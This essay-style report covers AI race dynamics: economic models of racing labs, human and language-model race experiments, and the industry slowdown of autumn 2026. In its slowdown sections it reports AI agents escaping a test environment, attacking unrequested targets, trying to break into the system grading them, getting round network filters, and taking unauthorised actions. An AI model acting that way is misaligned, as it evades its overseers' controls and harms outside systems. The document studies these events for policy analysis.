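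In their model, two firms develop the same technology at the same fixed speed. Either can stop at any time but cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and this risk stays the same or grows as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

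A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue until the monthly risk of disaster is as large as the monthly growth in its future profits. For example, it should continue if another month of work would raise those profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm is rational, knows that the other is too, and sees immediately when the other stops. Under these conditions, the race always ends by the point where a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stood still. If both firms reach that point and one stops, the other will prefer to stop too, because its rival's technology is no longer advancing. The first firm can foresee this, so it can stop safely without a treaty.

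The race also goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology. In several versions of the model it goes only a little further, so competition adds little to the danger. The danger may still be high, because the monopolist in the model cares only about its own profits and might accept a monthly risk of disaster that the public would consider outrageous.

The outcome can be far worse if firms learn of each other's decisions slowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, the other firm responds too late to make stopping worthwhile. Both may then carry on forever, in which case disaster is certain. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first, so they overshoot the safe limit. Under some further conditions, the average overshoot is at most roughly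 proportional to the average delay.

Finally, each firm may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. To study the effect of trust, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology so dangerous that each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did. If trust is low, two rational firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If trust is high, they will probably stop, and the chance that they race forever is roughly proportional to the square of the chance that a rival is crazy, so halving the second cuts the first to about a quarter.

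When trust is at an intermediate level, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop. A firm that can soon confirm its rival has stopped loses little by continuing until then. When both firms reason like this, neither stops first. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only if detection gets faster still. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the access of an employee would speed up detection, but on this model a modest improvement could do harm if the companies only partly trust each other.

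These findings are compatible with the 2013 result that information is dangerous, because they concern a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and therefore how close the race is, but they can't make their own caution depend on a rival's. Fudenberg and Koh let firms learn whether a rival has stopped, so they can respond with restraint of their own. AI companies might therefore do better to agree to reveal whether dangerous training has stopped than to publish exactly who is ahead. In practice, inspectors who could verify that training had stopped would probably also learn much about who is ahead.

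The model strengthens the case for racing by assuming that the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. A company trailing a reckless leader therefore adds no risk until it overtakes.

Hidden progress causes similar trouble when firms can adjust their speed as well as stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a model in which two firms decide how fast to advance as the safe level of capability gradually rises. They can race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hiding their capabilities makes it harder for them to hold back together, because one firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival can respond.

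### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a different model to measure what makes AI labs hurry. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

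A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level. In Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth three times the value each lab has without it. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

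Gan assumes that the period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe. These figures, the most alarming ones, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The table shows how they change when the three labs compete under other conditions, or follow a common rule that gives each the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint value.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
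|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the difference with a "hurdle", the amount by which another month of delay must reduce the risk before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the hurdle is only 0.25% a month, which reflects a preference for getting money sooner. For a racing lab it is about 8.3%, made up of three parts:

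- 0.25 points come from the same preference for earlier money.
- 0.5 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up endangers the value of all three labs, but counts only its own loss.
- 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. A month's head start takes some of the other labs' chance of winning, which benefits one lab but adds nothing to their joint value.

The contest therefore accounts for about 94% of the gap between the two hurdles. Its share of the extra risk varies with the calculation, because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the harm that their speed does strengthen each other. If Gan ends the contest first, by making the prize independent of speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If Gan first makes each lab count all the harm, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest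 then contributes only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it drops to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%.

Gan set the strength of the contest to whatever value makes the labs choose the 50% research share that the scenario assumes, rather than measuring how strongly the prize motivates real labs. The value was therefore bound to be large, as Gan acknowledges. The calculation does show that, on these assumptions, impatience and indifference to other labs' losses cannot explain such speed. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed below about 12%, no strength of contest would make the labs choose that share. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, and that labs never adjust their initial pace.

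Gan's results about policy are probably more useful than the percentages. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to about 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

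Gan also tested what happens if only one lab holds back. If that lab slows a great deal, its rivals slow part of the way, but risk falls much less than under a common rule. A small slowdown leaves the rivals' pace unchanged in the main scenario, but that depends on the exact size of the prize. If the prize were larger, rivals would slow too, and if it were smaller, they would speed up. A developer that assumes its pace doesn't affect its rivals could therefore be wrong in either direction.

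Gan's more surprising result is that if every lab published its discoveries about capability immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. None could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab would also take the whole danger into account, because its research would advance all the others. Anthropic has withheld such research for fear of speeding up its rivals, which may well be sensible for a company acting alone. Gan's result requires every lab to publish all such discoveries immediately. It also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read them too.

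### People in an AI race

Models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how real people behave. Of the 471 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, with 2.4 units against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

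A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the number of times the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would average 59 units each in a nine-round race, and two who always chose Unsafe would average about 7.

From the second round onwards, the 60% and 90% groups both chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing their first results, the figure was 64%, a modest but statistically significant difference. Participants who had picked riskier gambles from a set of six before the race were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

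The researchers also looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people followed their rivals. In a version of the analysis that treats each influence separately, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, though this effect was weaker.

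The evidence for the title's claim that "falling behind drives unsafe development" is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the relationship was slightly reversed. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so careless players tend to lead regardless of how they feel about falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign players' positions in the race, and they warn against treating these associations as causal.

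The experiment also can't show whether competition itself makes people careless, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the same technology alone. It does suggest that a careless step by one competitor invites another from a rival, which is how an effect on rivals would begin. This is an argument for AI companies to make their caution visible as well.

### Language models in the same race

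In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They recorded 60 players' worth of choices from each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

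The models differed widely. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Players with similar averages could also behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of choices into eleven common patterns. Human sequences appeared in all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

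Risk affected some models much more than it affected people. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% at the highest. Neither OpenAI model changed much in any consistent direction.

A sentence describing the company's executive often affected the models' choices more than anything in the game did. When Pham and colleagues changed that description from the most cautious of six levels to the most daring, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk had almost no relationship with their unsafe choices, but the researchers measured that appetite before the race, whereas they told the models how to behave. The models' response probably reflects how readily they follow such descriptions, and is weak evidence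 about any lasting preference for risk.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating the expected payoff. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but a model can make a sensible-looking choice without having followed the race.

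The experiments also included races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither showed the steady increase in danger with more players that the 2013 model predicts when teams don't know one another's capability. But this is a poor test of the prediction, because the payoffs changed with the number of players and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

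When the prompt didn't describe an executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described a daring executive, it took more risks when it was ahead, choosing Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because unsafe choices put a player in the lead. The human results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

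### What the players were competing for

Neither experiment tests a racing argument. The players competed for a private prize, and nobody asked them whether the world would be better off if they won. A player had no reason to think that a rival would use the technology worse, and no way to act on such a belief. Also, only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. A loser could take every risk and still keep the earnings from each round. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would harm people who never took part in the race.

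The experiments therefore resemble a race between profit-seeking firms more than the race Saunders's Alice faces. Alice might be more careful than these players because she counts harm to other people, or less careful because someone who believes that a rival's victory would be terrible can justify risks that nobody would take for £2. To find out, researchers could let each winner decide how a sum of money helps or harms outsiders, and make those outsiders share the cost of a disaster. Before the race, they could ask both players which of them would be the better winner. If both players in most pairs named themselves, the experiment would reproduce the disagreement among the four labs, and the researchers could measure how much extra risk that disagreement led the players to take.

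## The slowdown of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, had earlier that year dropped its promise to pause, argued that the whole industry should slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly backed him within a day. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped or delayed some of their own training without waiting for the other. The autumn is therefore a small but useful test of the claim that one company cannot slow down unless its rivals do.

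### Two pauses over the summer

OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training before Amodei wrote anything. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks in late July, after thousands of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) links that pause to two incidents reported in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also suspended some tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

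Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's. But each disclosed its pause only afterwards, so neither pause could have encouraged a rival to stop at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, a firm that stops first counts on the other to notice soon and stop too.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The first of his two reasons for changing his view was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work to build their successors. He feared that progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the resulting systems.

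The second was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. Within 6 to 12 months, he thought, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had already had milder incidents.

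He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not coherently deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have these faults, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

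This is a sensible reason to change one's mind, but it weakens Anthropic's earlier argument for staying at the frontier. In February, Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause partly by saying that a developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. If today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as Amodei later wrote, a company could stop building better ones for a year and still have plenty to study.

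### What he asked of rivals

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

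Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting evaluators, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. This step does not in itself slow a company down, though evaluators may find problems that take time to fix. The steps that would directly limit the pace of development needed other companies or governments to take part. Amodei also noted that some coordination was legally difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

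Amodei thought a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead. In the earlier example of four labs, each lab's chance of winning stays at 25% if all of them hold back. Amodei was proposing a similar arrangement to his competitors, but he did not offer to slow Anthropic down if they refused.

Altman promised to adopt the evaluators, and Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. The Business Times reported these replies in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) and also questioned whether competition authorities would permit a joint slowdown. Adopting the evaluators was the one specific step that did not require OpenAI to slow down, and none of the three men offered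 to limit his own company's pace.

There was some reason to wait for action rather than rely on statements. Anthropic had earlier called for a coordinated slowdown and then released a powerful model it had been withholding, as The Next Web pointed out in a timeline of the company's year.

### Doubts about motives and incentives

Three days after the essay, Martin described the pressures against a slowdown in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks had fallen in the days after the essay. One forecast put investment in AI at up to 2.5% of American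 economic output in 2027, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably hurt the whole economy, which gives the government a reason to dislike a slowdown too.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times suspected that American executives were using safety to protect their market position. The fall in AI stocks is slight evidence against this, because a company about to sell shares does not obviously gain by making investors nervous. But the suspicion could still be partly right, since a joint slowdown would tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was already ahead.

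In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thought that company was Anthropic. Karpf, who has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos, was willing to believe that Amodei was sincere. But he noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and he expected Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale, saying the company had to be able to make confident decisions about safety first. That removed one source of pressure, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

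Karpf's main objection was that the AI industry should not set its own pace. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay AI evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned a fifth as much for similar work, he argued, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were supposed to check. If investors in Anthropic paid them more, they would hardly be independent. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

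He went too far when he said Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay had already asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. His point about pay and careers is stronger, and a law would not fix that problem unless somebody other than the companies paid the evaluators. His worry about access also has a precedent. METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, had reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic removed some of the forecasts from what METR could publish.

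### OpenAI stops training again

On 20 September, eight days after the essay, an OpenAI agent got round the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. While practising a search task on a stored copy of the web, it found a gap in the network filters and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. The breach was small, but it showed that the security improvements OpenAI had announced in August were not enough. OpenAI admitted that its argument that the training run was safe had assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

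OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any internal use that gave them access to tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause was to last until the company had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tried harder to break the system itself.

The conditions for ending OpenAI's September pause did not depend on competitors, unlike its rival clause and Anthropic's commitments to delay. OpenAI stopped until it had fixed a fault, and it judged for itself whether the fault was fixed. It had its own strong reason to fix it properly, because its agents had already broken into government websites in the United States and Australia.

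OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, but the company kept selling the models it had already released. On 29 September it launched a range of new products, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack other organisations' systems. If that report is correct, a slightly slower schedule earlier in the year might have made both pauses unnecessary.

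### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it, as did Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

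1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

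The second and third layers address a weakness that the September escape had just exposed. OpenAI believed its controls worked, and a separate team assigned to test them might have found the gap before the escape. The fourth layer could help if managers ignore warnings, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did.

But the companies did not agree to slow down or to hold back a model that failed an audit, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

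Because every large American developer signed the accord on the same day, none of the six had to go first, which avoids the problem Martin described. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could give them a place to discuss pace if competition law allowed it. But the measures they agreed to in September require a company to spend money and give up some secrecy, and delay its work very little. That is probably why all six could sign, including Nvidia, which sells chips to the others and would lose business in a real slowdown.

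### Anthropic's delay and its two-week wait

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Anthropic wanted time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

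He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay could use up almost half of its lead. But better security makes it harder for a competitor to steal the lead that remains, so part of the delay improves Anthropic's chance of winning.

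The delay does much less to postpone danger. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was continuing its research in the meantime. The training run that begins in January can use whatever its researchers have discovered since November.

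One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pre-training one set of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Outsiders can't settle the question, but evaluators with the access Amodei proposed could. He wrote in the second essay that Anthropic had begun working with some.

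Amodei also announced that after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and he described it as an experiment.

Suppose Anthropic's existing model lets its researchers do two days' work in one, and the new model would let them do two and a half. During the 14-day wait they do 28 days' work instead of 35, and afterwards they need about 3 days with the new model to make up the difference. If the new model let them do four days' work in one, they would need 7 days. So the wait delays research only slightly while models improve gradually, and by more when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is when a slower pace would be most useful. The rule doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the new model in the meantime.

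Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept to a two-week wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the wait could matter more than the pre-training delay, which newspapers gave at least as much attention.

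### The law he wants

The rest of Amodei's essay outlined a federal law on frontier AI. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the models. Companies would need to have evaluators working inside them. The government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also limit capabilities that had advanced faster than safety measures, and would set a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen.

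The proposal answers part of Karpf's criticism, because it would give the government power over Anthropic as well as its competitors. Amodei also opposed using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter laws or to protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to keep regulators away would be unlikely to take these positions.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is also four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself. Amodei evidently considers 60 days useful, yet Anthropic chose 14 while its competitors have no such rule. The difference roughly indicates how long the company thinks it can wait if others don't. Lifland estimates that the proposed wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months.

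Lifland welcomed the idea but thought it was far too little. He thinks the risks will become very small only after many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would accept a racing argument and resume, but as slowly as the US could without losing. Amodei's second essay rejects a pause and asks only for a slower pace and efforts to coordinate with China on safety.

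### How Amodei squares this with staying in front

Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", not an attempt to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He gives recruitment as an example. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

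On this account, Anthropic needs to attract talented people, which is easier for a leading company, but it does not need to win. Amodei admits in a footnote that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic would then lose only some of its influence by slowing down, so the two positions can be consistent.

But Amodei still relies on racing arguments elsewhere. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Anthropic explained its new scaling policy by saying that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who sympathised with Anthropic, described its aim in the terms Amodei rejects. They supposed that things had about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic built AI quickly and 60% if anyone else did, and concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. That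 20-point difference is exactly the break-even figure in the first example of Alice and Bob, so the risky step in that example would be hard to justify even on a supporter's numbers.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages two races at once. It shows its competitors better safety practices, but it also pushes them towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", so the trade seems poor to him, especially if the company could spread the same practices from second place. He also complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

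Whether Anthropic's influence does more good than harm depends largely on that assertion. If careful engineering is enough to make superintelligence safe, spreading good habits could be worth some extra speed. If nobody yet knows how to make it safe, a field full of companies with Anthropic's habits would still be heading for disaster, and the extra speed would bring it slightly sooner. Amodei does not estimate how much Anthropic speeds up the field, so even readers who share his optimism cannot judge the trade-off.

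### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Taken at face value, this rules out the strongest arguments for racing, since no rival, however bad, would justify building a system that people could not control. It is also much firmer than the answer the senior executive gave Saunders in 2023.

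Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each correct word. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity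 could miss some of the abilities that matter most.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They argued that the rules had to be shared so that careful companies would not fall behind. The proposal doesn't require OpenAI to give up anything until there is an agreement.

### Did anyone slow down alone?

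The table compares the main steps of the autumn.

| Step | Does it give up any chance of winning? | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, some training time | No |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Hardly | No |
| White House accord | Hardly | All six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Yes, at least six weeks on one model, partly offset by better security | No |
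| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A little, and more if AI research speeds up | No, though Anthropic wants a longer wait only if it binds everyone |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Not yet | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, so the claim that one company can't slow down without the others is false if taken literally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that both companies acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither would have accepted that disadvantage.

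The most likely explanation is that the delays were also in the companies' own interest. A developer whose agents attack strangers' computers angers governments and customers, and one whose model weights are stolen loses its lead. Like Grace's people on thin ice, a company may do better by slowing down for a while even if it cares only about itself. This is good news, but it suggests that a company will slow down alone only while the delay is in its own interest.

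Anthropic's defenders usually make a weaker claim. Favaro and Clark had argued in June that a pause by one lab would change who was ahead and achieve much less than a joint pause. The autumn delays don't contradict this, because they lasted only weeks, less than the usual gap between companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within a few months of each other. They didn't show what happens to a leading company that stops for a year while the others continue.

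The slowdown has also had little visible effect on rivals so far. OpenAI answered Amodei's second essay with a proposal but did not announce a matching delay or waiting period, and Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced one either. But five days is too short a time to judge, and a competitor that sped up in response would probably not announce it. Anthropic could still extend its delay beyond January, or end the 14-day experiment the first time a rival overtakes it.

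## Rules for those who race, and the objections to them

In autumn 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic decided case by case when to slow down and when to resume. Saunders thinks people in their position should set rules in advance. Someone who picks whichever action seems best has no protection against being wrong about the world, or against having their judgement distorted by money and colleagues. A physicist in the 1940s, for example, could have found plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project, and also for using the bomb on Japan.

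### Why not calculate each time?

Saunders considers his approach closer to rule consequentialism than to act consequentialism. An act consequentialist judges each act by its own results. A rule consequentialist asks which rules would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them, and counts an act as wrong if those rules forbid it.

The philosopher Brad Hooker defends the second view in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020). He gives several reasons not to make everyday moral decisions by calculating the expected results of each act. People often don't know their options or what would follow from them. Finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. Their own interests distort their estimates. And nobody could trust a person who would lie or break a promise whenever they privately calculated that doing so would have better results.

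Philosophers who reject rule consequentialism mostly accept these reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), no serious philosopher now recommends deciding everything by calculation, even among those who think only an act's results make it right or wrong. So Saunders doesn't need to settle the theoretical dispute. One reader of his essay thought the same principles followed from act consequentialism, provided people admitted how often they misjudge unfamiliar problems.

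Hooker's point about the time and effort spent on decisions does not apply well to AI. His example is a man who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles and loses 45 minutes every working day because he has to walk. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model has far more at stake, and months of analysis could be a small sacrifice by comparison. Hooker's points about bias and trust do apply. A company with billions of dollars at stake is likely to underestimate the harm to others, and Bob will not rely on Alice's promise to pause if he knows she will break it when her calculation changes.

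Hooker also compares two ways of making 1,000 decisions. One leads to the best possible act 990 times and to disaster 10 times. The other never leads to the best act, but always to one that is only slightly worse. The second may well be better overall. Saunders has the same preference, and when a failure would be impossible to undo, he fears the losses from acting more than the losses from not acting.

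A racer can object that Bob's victory might also be impossible to undo. That is true, but the danger from Alice's step is more direct, because the step adds risk whoever wins. It helps only if it changes the winner, Bob really is worse, and his advantage would last. If she is wrong about any of these, she has added the risk for no benefit.

### The eight principles

Saunders's principles still require some calculation, but they limit how the actor may calculate and say who should check the result. He says little about how outsiders could verify that a company was following the principles, so the last column of the table suggests some ways.

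| Principle | Error it guards against | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow | A few interested people gamble with everyone's safety | Who took part, and what they stood to gain |
| 2. Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit | Mistaking a hopeful guess for proof of safety | The written case and the independent reviews |
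| 3. Have an exit strategy | Racing on after the reason has gone | Dated conditions, and what the company did when they were met |
| 4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race | Racing a rival who is not close | Old forecasts of rivals' progress, compared with what rivals released |
| 5. Weigh how bad the rival's victory would be against the risks of racing | Assuming the rival is much worse | The estimate, and whether people with no stake agree |
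| 6. Seriously attempt alternatives | Treating the race as unavoidable | Offers made and answers received |
| 7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable | Losing all say over how others use one's work | Who can overrule or remove the person in charge |
| 8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles | Staying with a group one no longer trusts | Not much, apart from resignations and whistleblowers' reports |

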